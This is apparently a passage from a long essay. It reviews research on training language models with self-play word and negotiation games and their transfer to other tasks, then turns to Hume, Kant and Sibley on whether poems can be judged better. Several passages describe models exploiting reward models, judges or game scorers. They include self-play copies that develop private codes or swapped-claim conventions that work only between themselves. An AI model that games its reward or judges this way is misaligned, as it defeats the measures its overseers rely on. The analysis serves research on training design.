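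A language model can write both the rules and the code. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games for a collection called gg-bench, which cost $1,162. They removed games that crashed, went on too long or needed too much computing power, and trained game-playing programs on the rest by self-play. They kept a game only if one version of the trained player could beat another more than 80% of the time, which is a sensible test of whether there is any skill to learn.

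Only 126 games survived, which raises the cost of writing a usable game to about $9, not counting the cost of training the players. The researchers inspected ten by hand and found that the code followed the rules in all of them. That is encouraging, but even if a quarter of the games were faulty, a random sample of ten would have about a 6% chance of containing no faulty ones. They also noticed that a game about prime factors only lists primes up to 50, so it could fail if the players reached an exceptionally large number.

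The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games grew from 20.3% of the original set to 36.7% of the final one, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. About 46 of the 203 number games survived, but only about 12 of the 311 combat games. Verma and colleagues suggest that winning and losing are harder to describe and program in combat games, as Meckel would have expected. They also removed games with too many possible moves, giving word games as an example. So the method is cheap and apparently fairly reliable, but mostly for games that were already easy to score.

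The rule that takes the least work to write is a sentence in English, such as "no translations", that a language model applies. The model can also handle cases the designer never thought of. This is Verdy's free Kriegsspiel with a machine as umpire, so it too depends on a very good umpire. The model that checked mathematics answers for Cai and colleagues was not a very good umpire, even though every question had a known answer. A machine umpire also has to judge players that have practised against its weaknesses in millions of games, which no Prussian umpire had to do.

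Meckel's compromise may suit a model better. The designer could ask the model one narrow question at a time, such as "Does this clue contain a foreign word?", and have a program work out the result from the answers. The model's mistakes would still matter, but they would be easier to find than in a single overall verdict, because a person could check each answer separately.

### Schaul's argument for many narrow games

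Because rules for a whole domain take so much work to write, one alternative is to write small games and train on a great many of them. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the most careful argument for this. He asks how a model could keep improving by exchanging words inside a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started. His example is a circle of philosophers who go on talking for thousands of years. The paper is theoretical, and he deliberately ignores what is feasible soon.

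His first premise is that learning needs feedback that agrees with what the outside observer wants, and keeps agreeing as the model changes. He finds that the usual ways of training language models don't provide this. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but that is only loosely related to being useful. People's preferences are what the observer wants by definition, but if people have to be asked, the system is no longer closed. A reward model can represent their preferences inside the system, but the model in training can learn to exploit it. His example of better feedback is a system that earns a point for every new proof that a program verifies, and that might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty.

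The second condition is that the model's experience must keep covering everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee this. Even a perfect judge of poetry couldn't reward an elegy if the model only ever wrote limericks. The third condition is enough computing power and memory, which Schaul sets aside on the assumption that they may keep growing.

He then argues that a language game meets both needs. He defines it as a protocol for one or more players that can be written as code and gives each player a score at the end. Playing produces new text, and the score provides feedback. He claims that any interactive way of generating data with usable feedback is a language game, and calls this almost a tautology. That makes the claim hard to dispute, but it also means the claim can't show that good games exist, since a contest to write the longest poem also fits the definition.

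Taboo with a string check meets the requirement for code, but free Kriegsspiel meets it only if a model replaces the umpire, because nobody has written down how the umpire decides. The requirement also allows contests that need a judge, since a program can send two poems to a judge model and record the verdict. Schaul counts debates and role-play among his examples. Writing the protocol as code can therefore give a game a definite winner, but the winner may still depend on a judge, and the score may not be valid.

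Schaul thinks that designers can find a reliable score for each narrow game, while a single score for everything is elusive, even if it is possible in principle. A wide range of games would also help with coverage. The system would then need a schedule of games to play, and he calls this schedule a meta-game.

Finally, he argues that no single game has to match the observer's wishes exactly. A "meta-critic" only needs to decide which games do more good than harm, and it can do so after the model has played them for a while. He thinks noticing bad behaviour afterwards may be much easier than designing games that prevent it. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because designers can use imperfect games that are easy to make, like those in gg-bench, and throw away the ones that turn out badly.

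### Games that keep changing

*Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Wen, Wan and Zhang, 2025) makes a related proposal, in which the games keep changing. Players swap roles, so a model asks the questions in one round and answers them in the next. The rewards vary, and may cover logic, originality or ethical norms. The rules also change during training. For example, a person and a model writing a story together may suddenly have to add a plot twist.

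Changing the rules would give a model less time to exploit any one loophole. But every new rule needs a new check, which adds to the work of writing rules, and a reward for originality needs a judge. Wen and colleagues also want people to take part, which would open Schaul's closed system to outside input. They warn that extreme forms of self-play without outside signals can collapse, because training amplifies any drift towards easy or degenerate text.

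Their test of whether a system has escaped stagnation is weaker than their proposal. They write p with a subscript t for the distribution of the text chosen for training in round t, and D for a measure of the difference between two distributions. A system is stagnating if D stays below a small threshold from one round to the next. It is expanding if the average change over T rounds is above some positive threshold Δ:

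$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(p_t, p_{t-1}) > \Delta$$

This measures change, which may or may not be improvement. A model whose language drifted steadily into gibberish would pass.

### Who chooses the games?

Schaul also imagines a model that chooses its own games and writes new ones. The gg-bench results make this more plausible. o1 won only 36% of its matches against the trained players in games it had invented, so a model can evidently write games that it can't yet play well. But Schaul concedes that choosing games lacks the well-defined feedback that playing them provides. He leaves open whether a stand-in, such as how fast the model is learning, would be enough.

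In mathematics, a designer could choose games by testing the model on problems it hadn't seen. In poetry, somebody would have to decide whether the model now wrote better poems, so the judge whom the games were supposed to replace would still be needed as the meta-critic. The judge would have much less work, however. Suppose there are 200 candidate games, and readers compare poems that the model wrote before and after training on each one. If a game raises the model's win rate against its earlier version from 50% to 53%, that difference reaches two standard errors after about 1,100 comparisons, which makes 220,000 comparisons for all 200 games. At two minutes each, fifty readers could finish in about a month.

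That is expensive, but far cheaper than having people judge every attempt in training. It is also safer, because two hundred decisions to keep or drop a game give a model much less opportunity to exploit the readers' tastes than millions of rewards would. This advantage shrinks if the model keeps writing new games and the readers have to keep choosing among them. Even with a fixed list, about five of 200 useless games would seem to help by luck, and testing games one at a time would miss any that help only in combination.

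### Dialects and polarization

The isolated village in *Self-Play By Analogy* develops its own dialect because nothing pushes its speech towards a common standard. But people who played chess in isolation would still discover good strategies, according to the post, because bad ones lose. A second AI that translated the dialect wouldn't solve the problem, since it would have to learn from the same limited supply of human text.

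The post makes a similar argument about beliefs. Psychologists have found that people who lean the same way on a subject tend to become more extreme when they discuss it among themselves, partly because they mostly hear arguments for the side they favour. A model that talks only to itself likewise has only the arguments it started with. The author is very uncertain about this prediction, but expects the model to become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

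Training on a game's score can push a model to improve in ways that plain conversation doesn't, but only at whatever the score depends on. In Taboo, two copies of a model that learn together can win by inventing a private code, so the score encourages them to invent one. The designer could instead have the clues guessed by an older copy that no longer learns, or by a varied group of people and unrelated models, so that each clue has to make sense to someone who had no part in inventing the code. A group whose members change would be safer than a single fixed guesser, whose quirks the model could exploit.

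Polarization also depends on how a game decides its winner. If a player wins by convincing a copy of itself, the score will favour arguments that the model already finds persuasive. If the winner is decided by a recorded answer hidden from the players, a player with a mistaken belief will tend to lose. This is not possible for questions without a recorded answer, including most questions about which poem is better.

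The post's solution is to let AI systems learn directly from the world, so that mistakes have consequences. Schaul keeps his system closed, but he accepts that preventing drift and narrowing may be very hard. The objection therefore seems strongest against unscored talk and games between partners that learn together, and weaker against games with an outside guesser or a recorded answer.

### Can narrow scores add up?

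Even if each game works as intended, the scores may not add up to the quality that somebody wanted. Suppose that each score measures this quality with some error. If every error has variance σ², any two errors have correlation ρ, and the designer averages the scores of n games, the variance of the error in the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the games' errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero, and adding games can make the average as accurate as we like. But if ρ is 0.2, averaging ten games reduces the variance to 28% of a single game's, a hundred games reduce it only to 21%, and no number of games can bring it below 20%. The errors might well be correlated. For instance, many games that involve giving information could favour longer texts. Adding more of these games wouldn't remove the bias, although adding one with a strict word limit might.

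Average scores also don't measure how well qualities fit together. A model might become excellent at three games that separately reward rhyme, vivid description and surprise. Asked for a funeral poem, it might then use all three, even though a vivid description of the body or a surprise ending would be inappropriate. A good poet knows when to leave something out, and none of these games teaches that. A designer could add a game that rewards restraint, but its rules would have to specify when restraint is appropriate, which is as open a question as the one the narrow games were meant to avoid.

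Schaul could reply that the scores don't need to add up to anything. On his account, a game is worth including if playing it makes the model better at what the observer wants, whatever the game's own score measures. Chess players study endgames because the practice helps, not because endgame scores add up to a full game. For word games, the proposal therefore depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks other than the one trained on, and only experiments can show how much transfer occurs.

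## Word games with a checkable winner, and what models learned from them

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups trained language models on games whose winner a program could determine. Most of them then tested whether the training also helped on other tasks, such as mathematics problems. The models nearly always got better at the games. The effect on other tasks is less clear, partly because any extra training might have produced some of the gains.

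### A duel over a secret word

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. One player, the attacker, receives a secret word and tries to make the other player, the defender, say it in conversation, without saying it first. The defender knows that there is a secret word and may try to guess it, using a set phrase that begins "I know the word!". The defender wins if the guess is correct and loses otherwise. If nobody has won after five turns each, the game is a draw.

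In one round between two copies of a trained model, the secret word was "vaccine". The attacker mentioned an article about public health and asked for one of the most effective ways to protect against certain diseases. The defender suggested vaccination. The attacker agreed, then asked what we call the substance injected into our bodies to help fight disease. The defender used the set phrase to guess "vaccine" and won.

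A program can make this ruling by comparing strings. It starts with a list of forms of the secret word, such as its plural and versions ending in "-ed" or "-ing". It finds none of them in the attacker's questions, so the attacker has broken no rule. It then searches the defender's ordinary remarks. "Vaccination" was evidently not on the list, so the defender did not lose in the first exchange, though people playing at a table might well have given the round to the attacker at that point. Finally, the program finds the set phrase and compares the guess with the secret word. In another round, it accepted the guess "rays" when the word was "ray".

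The attacker's aim is to make the defender "unconsciously" say the secret word, but no program can search a transcript for that. The program only checks whether the defender used the set phrase. In a round with the word "momentum", the attacker asked which property of a moving ball keeps it going in the same direction. The defender answered that it was momentum, and lost. This was a sensible answer to a physics question, and the defender may even have suspected that it was the secret word. The check determines the winner exactly, but it also means that the game partly rewards remembering to use the phrase.

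The program doesn't check the quality of the conversation either. In the "ray" round, which came from the most heavily trained model, the attacker asked the same muddled question about visible light twice in a row.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither followed the rules reliably at first, so both began by imitating the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played against copies of itself, with secret words from a list of 50,000 common words, and training made the winners' moves more likely. Each move got 80% as much credit as the one after it. The researchers repeated this stage three times and mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general abilities.

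The models won more often against GPT-4 after each stage. They also improved on standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about logic, science and common sense. LLaMA's average rose from 49.2 to 52.6 and Baichuan's from 54.2 to 56.8. But much of this gain came from imitating GPT-4 and from the extra instruction examples. Copies trained with both but without self-play scored 51.2 and 55.8, so self-play added only about 1.4 points for LLaMA and 1 point for Baichuan. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

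Self-play on two other guessing games produced worse results. LLaMA's average fell to 47.8 after Twenty Questions and was 48.8 after a game about guessing a city. Cheng and colleagues conclude that competition between the players helps. They may be right, but they also point out that the city game covers a narrow range of topics. Adversarial Taboo covered 50,000 words, so the variety of its conversations could explain part of the difference.

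### One negotiation, scored three ways

Deal or No Deal makes the effect of competition easier to see because a designer can change how competitive the game is without changing anything else. Two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of what every item is worth to them. They discuss the division, then each privately submits a claim. If the two claims add up to exactly the items available, the players score. Otherwise, both get nothing. A program can work out the result using only addition.

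Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, rewarded each player with

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

where X is the value of the player's own items and Y is the value of the other player's items. When λ is 1, the players share the total and the game is fully cooperative. When λ is 0, each cares only about their own items, though both still want a deal. When λ is −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, if a deal gives the players items worth 7 and 5, the cooperative reward is 12 for each of them, the mixed rewards are 7 and 5, and the strictly competitive rewards are 2 and −2.

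The researchers had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, then trained it to imitate the conversations that scored above average. They repeated this up to ten times. They also paid people to play against the models, and collected 1,175 of these games.

| | Mixed, against itself | Mixed, with people | Cooperative, against itself | Cooperative, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
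| Best average score after training | 5.8 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |

The gains were large and carried over to human partners, even though two copies that learn together could have developed habits that only they understood. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for such habits to form, or that modern language models are less prone to them than the small networks in earlier work.

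But the models had hardly become better negotiators. The untrained model reached a valid deal with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, because it invented items, contradicted itself and sent proposals in the wrong format. After training on the mixed game, it reached a deal in 96.4% of games against itself and 76.5% of games against people. Among games that ended in a deal, scores against people no longer rose with further training. With people, only 49% of the mixed games and 38% of the cooperative ones ended in a deal where neither player's score could rise without lowering the other's. Some of the rest ended without a deal, but in more than a third of the deals reached, one player could have scored higher without lowering the other's score.

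So the model had mainly learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items. It might have learned this without self-play. Another copy of GPT-3.5, trained on only 300 games between people, scored 4.8 against people in the mixed game, almost the same as the best self-play model.

Self-play failed when the game was strictly competitive. The trained model reached more deals with itself but did no better against GPT-4, and in early trials it reached no deal in roughly 95% of games with people. This happened because the model submitted the items that the other player should receive instead of claiming its own.

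Suppose there are three books, and the players agree that Ann will take two and Ben one. If both submit their own shares, or both submit the other's share, the claims add up to three and the program accepts the deal. But if Ann submits Ben's share and Ben submits his own, the total is only two and there is no deal. Two copies of a model that both submit the other player's share can therefore do well together and fail with almost everyone else.

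Competition failed here, which is odd because it has worked very well in chess. Liao and colleagues think that too few games produced a positive reward, so the few that did, including some with swapped claims, had too much influence. The scoring may also have contributed. With λ at −1, a player who expects to come out behind does better by ruining the deal, which gives both players zero, whereas a losing chess player has no equivalent option. Because winning games were rare, the researchers also kept games that ended in a deal but scored zero. This rewarded agreement, even though players in the competitive game had little reason to agree.

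### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains on other tasks after training models on games that involve less conversation: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip and gets one card, then decides whether to bet another chip. The higher card wins unless someone folds. In all three games, a program applies the rules and gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, or each player 0 for a draw. The models write out their reasoning before each move, but the program reads only the move.

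One model plays both sides, which creates a difficulty. Whoever goes first at noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore keep a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and subtract it from the reward R:

$$A = R - b$$

Training uses the advantage, A, which is the game's result minus the player's average result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, scored as 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

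With the correction, 400 training steps on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests from 34.0 to 44.5. Six tests covered mathematics, and the other two covered science and general knowledge. The models saw no problems from these tests during training. As a control, Liu and colleagues had copies of each model imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They also trained models against opponents that never changed. Performance collapsed when the opponent played at random. Training against a fixed Gemini model raised the win rate from zero to 62.5%, but improvement beyond those games was small and levelled off after an initial gain.

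Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games together. A game with three cards can't contain much mathematics, but it could teach a model to consider each possibility in turn. For example, a player with a jack who faces a bet will lose two chips by calling but only one by folding. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for such habits of reasoning in game records and solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and calculations of expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results fit the idea that the habits transferred, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores, and they depend on GPT-4.1's labels.

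Self-play may also have taught the model to produce usable answers, which would help on almost any test and could explain some of the gain. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, so it had learned to predict text but had no further training in following instructions. Against Gemini, it won only 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. It also did worse than random at Kuhn poker. To do worse than random, a model has to be bad at giving legal answers or at finishing the task.

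Two other results support this explanation. An instruction-tuned model, included for comparison, won 57.6% of its matches against Gemini across six games, close to the 59.5% won by the model trained on all three games. The instruction-tuned model was considerably better at the negotiation, winning 46.2% compared with 33.2%. Self-play also produced much smaller gains in models that already followed instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points on the eight tests, and a model that DeepSeek had already trained for reasoning gained 1.4.

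### Copying good games or playing them

Both studies with controls found that learning by imitation and from a reward had different effects. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *PLAYPEN*, using games that depend more on conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven games, including ordinary Taboo and versions of the word-guessing game Wordle, and kept eight others for testing, among them Codenames and some map-navigation games.

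A program called the Game Master passes messages between the players, checks them against the rules and calculates the score. A model's overall score multiplies the share of games it played without breaking the rules by how well it did in those games. A model that plays 80% of its games validly and achieves half the maximum score in them therefore gets 40% overall. This helpfully separates obeying the rules from playing well, which the average scores in Deal or No Deal combined.

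In Taboo, the program checks only the words themselves, so a clue like "not pleasing to the eye" is allowed for "ugly" even when "displeasing" is forbidden, an example given by Horst and colleagues.

The researchers trained the model to imitate 7,079 examples of successful play. For learning from a reward, they used an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model make several attempts at the same situation and makes it more likely to repeat those that score better than the others. Imitation improved the model on new rounds of the games it had trained on, but harmed other skills. GRPO used fewer examples, yet improved the model more evenly and didn't harm its other skills.

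*SPIRAL* reports a similar contrast. The DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason dropped from 60.4 to 58.3 when trained to imitate good games, and rose to 61.8 when trained by playing them. This is probably because imitation pulls the model towards every word of someone else's transcript, including words that had nothing to do with winning. A reward only separates the model's own better attempts from its worse ones, so it changes the model less. If so, training a writing model by having it play word games would be less likely to overwrite its existing style than training it to imitate transcripts.

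Horst and colleagues also argue that these games push models towards using language properly, because the players have to understand each other. The swapped claims in Deal or No Deal show that this isn't guaranteed when both players are copies of one model.

### Codenames and creative writing

Codenames, in which players connect unrelated words, is the closest of these games to literary skill. One player knows which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue. A partner who doesn't know the targets tries to pick them out. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) chose the game for *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* because people disagree about what is creative, but can check whether a guesser found the right words. Their example of a good clue is "platform" for "chair", "altar" and "stage".

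Psychologists often divide creative thinking into divergent thinking, which produces many possibilities, and convergent thinking, which picks the best one. Giving a good clue takes both, because the player has to think of remote connections and then choose one that fits the targets without suggesting any other word on the board.

The researchers simplified the game by removing the neutral words and the "assassin", a word that ends the game at once. They also split it into separate turns. For the clue-giving turns, the model in training wrote the clue and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not change during training, made the guesses. If T is the set of target words, N the set of words to avoid and G the set of guesses, the reward was

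$$\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N\cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G\setminus(T\cup N)|}{|G|}$$

The first part is the share of targets found, the second is the share of the words to avoid that were chosen, and the last is the share of guesses that weren't on the board. Suppose the targets are "chair", "altar" and "stage", the words to avoid are "tide", "wave", "salt" and "coral", and Gemini guesses "altar", "stage" and "wave". The reward is 2/3 − 1/4, or about 0.42. A clue for only one of the three targets could earn at most 1/3, so the formula favours clues that connect several words.

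Gemini, which the paper calls a "judge", guesses from the clue like a partner in Taboo and never rates it. The reward still depends on which connections this one model makes. The clues and boards for the guessing turns came from lists that Claude Opus wrote, so those turns rewarded the model being trained for making the same associations as Claude. This reliance on Gemini and Claude would matter little if they associate words as people do, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

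Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,680 examples, then evaluated them with 23 measures of creativity from ten tests. Training and testing cost about $3,000 in total. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on 20 of the 23 measures, but most changes were small. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.1% at finding one word that links three others, and from 57.1% to 59.6% at matching captions to *New Yorker* cartoons.

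The two smaller models improved on only 14 and 12 of the 23 measures. They also repeated themselves more when asked for words as different from one another as possible. The share of distinct words fell from 20% to 10% in the smallest model's answers, but rose from 26% to 28% in the largest model's.

On reasoning tests the pattern reversed. The smallest model solved 17 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 13, while the largest fell from 24 to 20. Deshpande and colleagues see a trade-off that changes direction with size, with larger models gaining creativity and smaller ones gaining precision. This is possible, but a difference of four problems can easily be luck, as they acknowledge. Three models are also too few to establish such a pattern.

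After training, the largest model got worse at Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four related groups, even though it resembles Codenames more than almost any other test the researchers used. The model solved 47.2% of puzzles, down from 50.8%. It reasoned for longer and more often put one word into two groups. When the researchers switched off its written reasoning, the trained and untrained versions solved the same number. Training on Codenames seems to have changed how long the model reasoned more than how well it connected words.

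### How much of the gain was transfer

Any training can change a model's scores, so the useful comparison is with a copy that had similar training but no self-play. The table gives the average test scores from the two studies that allow this comparison. The controls for the first two models were trained to imitate GPT-4 and on more instruction examples, and the controls for the others were trained to imitate games by Qwen3-32B. The studies used different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

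| Model | Study | Before | Control | After self-play | Lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cheng and colleagues | 49.2 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 1.4 |
| Baichuan-2-13B | Cheng and colleagues | 54.2 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Liu and colleagues | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Liu and colleagues | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 3.5 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Liu and colleagues | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 |
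| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Liu and colleagues | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 3.5 |

Self-play beat the control on average for all seven models, which is fairly good evidence that it adds something, but it did not win on every test. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, imitation did better than self-play on two of the mathematics tests. The control is also imperfect because it differs from self-play in the training method as well as in who played the games. To find out whether the games themselves matter, researchers would need a control that learned from rewards on something other than the games.

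It's unlikely that the scores rose only because almost any reward could raise them. Liu and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues on "spurious" rewards, which may improve a model's results by strengthening habits it already had. They reply that random opponents also supplied fairly arbitrary rewards, and those ruined the model. Octothinker's gain of 8 points also suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen models. However, the base models still had a lot to gain from simply learning to answer properly.

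The studies support one another only loosely. Separate teams found that games can improve other skills, but they used different games and tests, so none repeated another's experiment. *SPIRAL* appeared as a poster at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its reviewers found the work convincing, but acceptance does not show that anyone reran the experiments.

A model can also get better at a game without gaining the ability the game was meant to teach. The GPT-3.5 models scored many times more points at Deal or No Deal without negotiating better, and the model that trained against Gemini kept winning more after its other skills had stopped improving. Schaul's plan to try many games and keep the useful ones would catch such cases, as long as someone tests each model on the ability itself and not just on its game score.

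Hardly anyone has done this for literary skill. Of these five studies, only the one on Codenames reports scores for creative writing, and it used stories instead of poems. The largest model's creativity score rose from 2.67 to 2.86 on five-sentence stories, and its score on thousand-word stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. On the short stories, the smallest model's score fell and the middle one's stayed the same. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave these scores, so they reflect its preferences, which may differ from readers'. A program also found slightly more varied vocabulary in the largest model's short stories, but bad prose can easily have a varied vocabulary.

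Deshpande and colleagues say they couldn't afford a control to separate the effect of Codenames from that of reward training in general. In a simple control, one copy of a model could train on Codenames and another on arithmetic, with the same method and number of steps. Readers could then choose between the two copies' poems without knowing which copy wrote which. If they chose the Codenames copy's poems clearly more often, the game would probably have taught it something about writing, at least as those readers judge it.

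## Whether one poem can be better than another

Suppose readers prefer the poems by the copy that trained on Codenames. Are those poems better, or do people merely like them more? If being better just means being liked more, readers' votes are an ideal measure of quality, and the only problem is collecting enough of them. Otherwise, a model could win every vote and still write bad poems.

### Good critics as the standard

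In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile two views that most people hold at once. One is that taste is a feeling, and a feeling about a poem can't be false because it doesn't describe anything in the poem. A thousand different feelings about a poem can therefore all be right, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact can be true. The other view is that some verdicts are ridiculous. Hume thought that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, as the equal of John Milton might as well say that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He observed that people believe all tastes are equal only while they are comparing works of similar merit.

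Hume's solution was to make the feelings of good critics the standard. A good critic has good sense and no prejudice, has practised on many works of the same kind, and has compared them with one another. The critic also needs what Hume called delicacy, the ability to notice small things in a mixture. He illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with all five qualities, and he admitted that such critics are rare.

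He also warned that people agree about beauty more in words than in fact. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, because the words themselves express praise and blame, but critics disagree when they apply those words to a particular poem. Likewise, every judge on a panel would accept a rubric with a line for elegance, but they might give the same poem very different marks on that line.

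Critics of Hume often complain that his definition of a good poem is circular. They say he defines good poems as those that good critics approve, but we can recognize good critics only by seeing whether they approve of good poems. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) reviews the philosopher Peter Kivy's attempt to break the circle. Kivy argued that, of the qualities Hume requires of a critic, only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good, since anyone can check a critic for good sense or prejudice without making a judgment of taste. Windsor replies that delicacy is a problem too, because a delicate critic must both notice what is in the poem and respond with the right feeling, and nothing in the poem shows which feeling is right.

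Windsor's own defence uses another part of Hume's essay, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London, despite changes in religion, government and fashion. People can use this test to identify some good poems without first identifying good critics, then work out from those poems what tends to please, and use the results to test a critic's delicacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a remaining worry, that someone must decide whether a given critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons, which are also questions of value.

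The test of time does break the circle, but it is weaker than it looks. Later readers of Homer know he is famous, so their admiration is not fully independent of earlier readers' admiration. Reputations also change. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as ranking Ogilby as the equal of Milton, but many critics today would put Bunyan above Addison. The test also takes centuries, so it can help judge a model's new poem only indirectly, by showing which critics to ask.

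Hume thought that even good critics could disagree without either being at fault, when the cause was temperament or the customs of their age and country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He called such preferences innocent and said that no standard could decide between them. (He made an exception for poems that present cruelty or indecency without disapproval, which he considered a real fault.) So his standard can rank Milton above Ogilby, but it may not settle whether a very good love poem is better than a very good meditation.

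### A claim that nobody can prove

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant would not have been satisfied with a panel of critics, however good. He had read Hume's essay in translation and agreed that beauty is a matter of feeling. But in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), he argued that people who call something beautiful are claiming more than that they like it. Someone who calls a flower beautiful expects others to agree, whereas if one person loves its smell and it gives another a headache, neither expects the other to change.

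Yet someone who finds a poem beautiful can't prove to others that it is. Kant imagined a reader who dislikes a poem that a hundred other people praise. If they told him that what he took for a wood on the horizon was a town, he could reasonably accept that he was wrong. Their praise of the poem may make him wonder whether he has read enough poetry, but it can't convince him that the poem is beautiful. He also won't change his mind if the poet shows that every line obeys the rules of famous critics. He will suppose that the rules are wrong or don't apply here, just as he would judge a dish by its taste and not by its list of ingredients.

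Kant also describes a young poet who keeps believing in his poem although neither the public nor his friends like it. The poet may adapt his work to popular taste to win recognition, but this doesn't improve his own taste. His judgement improves later, with practice, when he sees for himself what was wrong. Rewarding a model for readers' approval would make it adapt its work to their taste, but might not improve its judgement.

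Kant described the problem as an antinomy, a pair of claims that seem to contradict each other although there is a good argument for both. The thesis is that a judgement of taste doesn't rest on concepts, since otherwise people could settle it by proof. The antithesis is that it does rest on concepts, since otherwise nobody could demand that others agree. Kant removed the contradiction by giving "concept" a different sense in each claim. In the thesis it means a definite concept, such as a rule about metre, and in the antithesis it means an indefinite one, the idea of something beyond the senses that underlies both the object and the people who judge it. Nobody can know anything about what this idea refers to, so it can't be used to prove a judgement of taste.

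One objection to Kant is that an idea about which nobody can know anything can't justify a demand for agreement. He answers that the alternatives are worse. If beauty were only what most people happen to like, people in the minority would be unusual but never mistaken. If beauty were a kind of perfection that reason could define, critics could prove their verdicts, which they can't. Readers who reject Kant's solution may still find that he described the problem correctly, since people do argue about poems as if there were something to get right, yet no argument forces them to agree.

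### A sonnet with perfect metre

The British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, reached a similar conclusion by examining how people use words such as "graceful", "moving" and "balanced". He called these aesthetic terms because applying them takes taste, whereas anyone who can count can see that a poem has fourteen lines. A poem's aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features like its number of lines, but according to Sibley, no list of such features is enough to guarantee an aesthetic quality.

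Aesthetic terms are unusual because no set of ordinary features, such as colours and shapes, guarantees that one applies. Four equal sides and four right angles guarantee that a figure is a square. "Intelligent" has no such neat definition, but once a person has done enough clever things it would be silly to deny that they are intelligent, and skill at chess never counts against it. Hart, the legal philosopher who wrote about scorers, had pointed out that an offer and an acceptance make a contract valid unless something such as fraud defeats it. "Delicate" doesn't follow even these looser rules. Pale colours and gentle curves are typical of delicate vases, but they are equally typical of insipid ones. Ordinary features can only rule an aesthetic quality out. For example, a picture made up entirely of very pale blues and greys can't be garish.

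Sibley observes that regular metre and rhyme may give one poem its power and make another monotonous. Imagine a sonnet that starts like this:

> The morning comes, and I get out of bed.
> I boil an egg and cut a slice of bread.

Suppose a poem opens with two plainly worded lines that rhyme, each with ten syllables and a stress on every second syllable. A program could confirm the rhyme, the syllable count and the stresses. If the whole poem continues like this, it will be perfectly regular and very dull. But if the third line is "I set two plates, as if you were not dead," the plain words and steady beat of the opening suggest someone numbly keeping to a routine. The qualities that would have made the first two lines dull now strengthen them, though their wording is the same.

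As with the haiku about winter, adding requirements wouldn't help much. A dull poet could meet a requirement for a metaphor in every fourth line by comparing the egg to the moon, and only somebody with taste could apply a rule that metaphors must be fresh.

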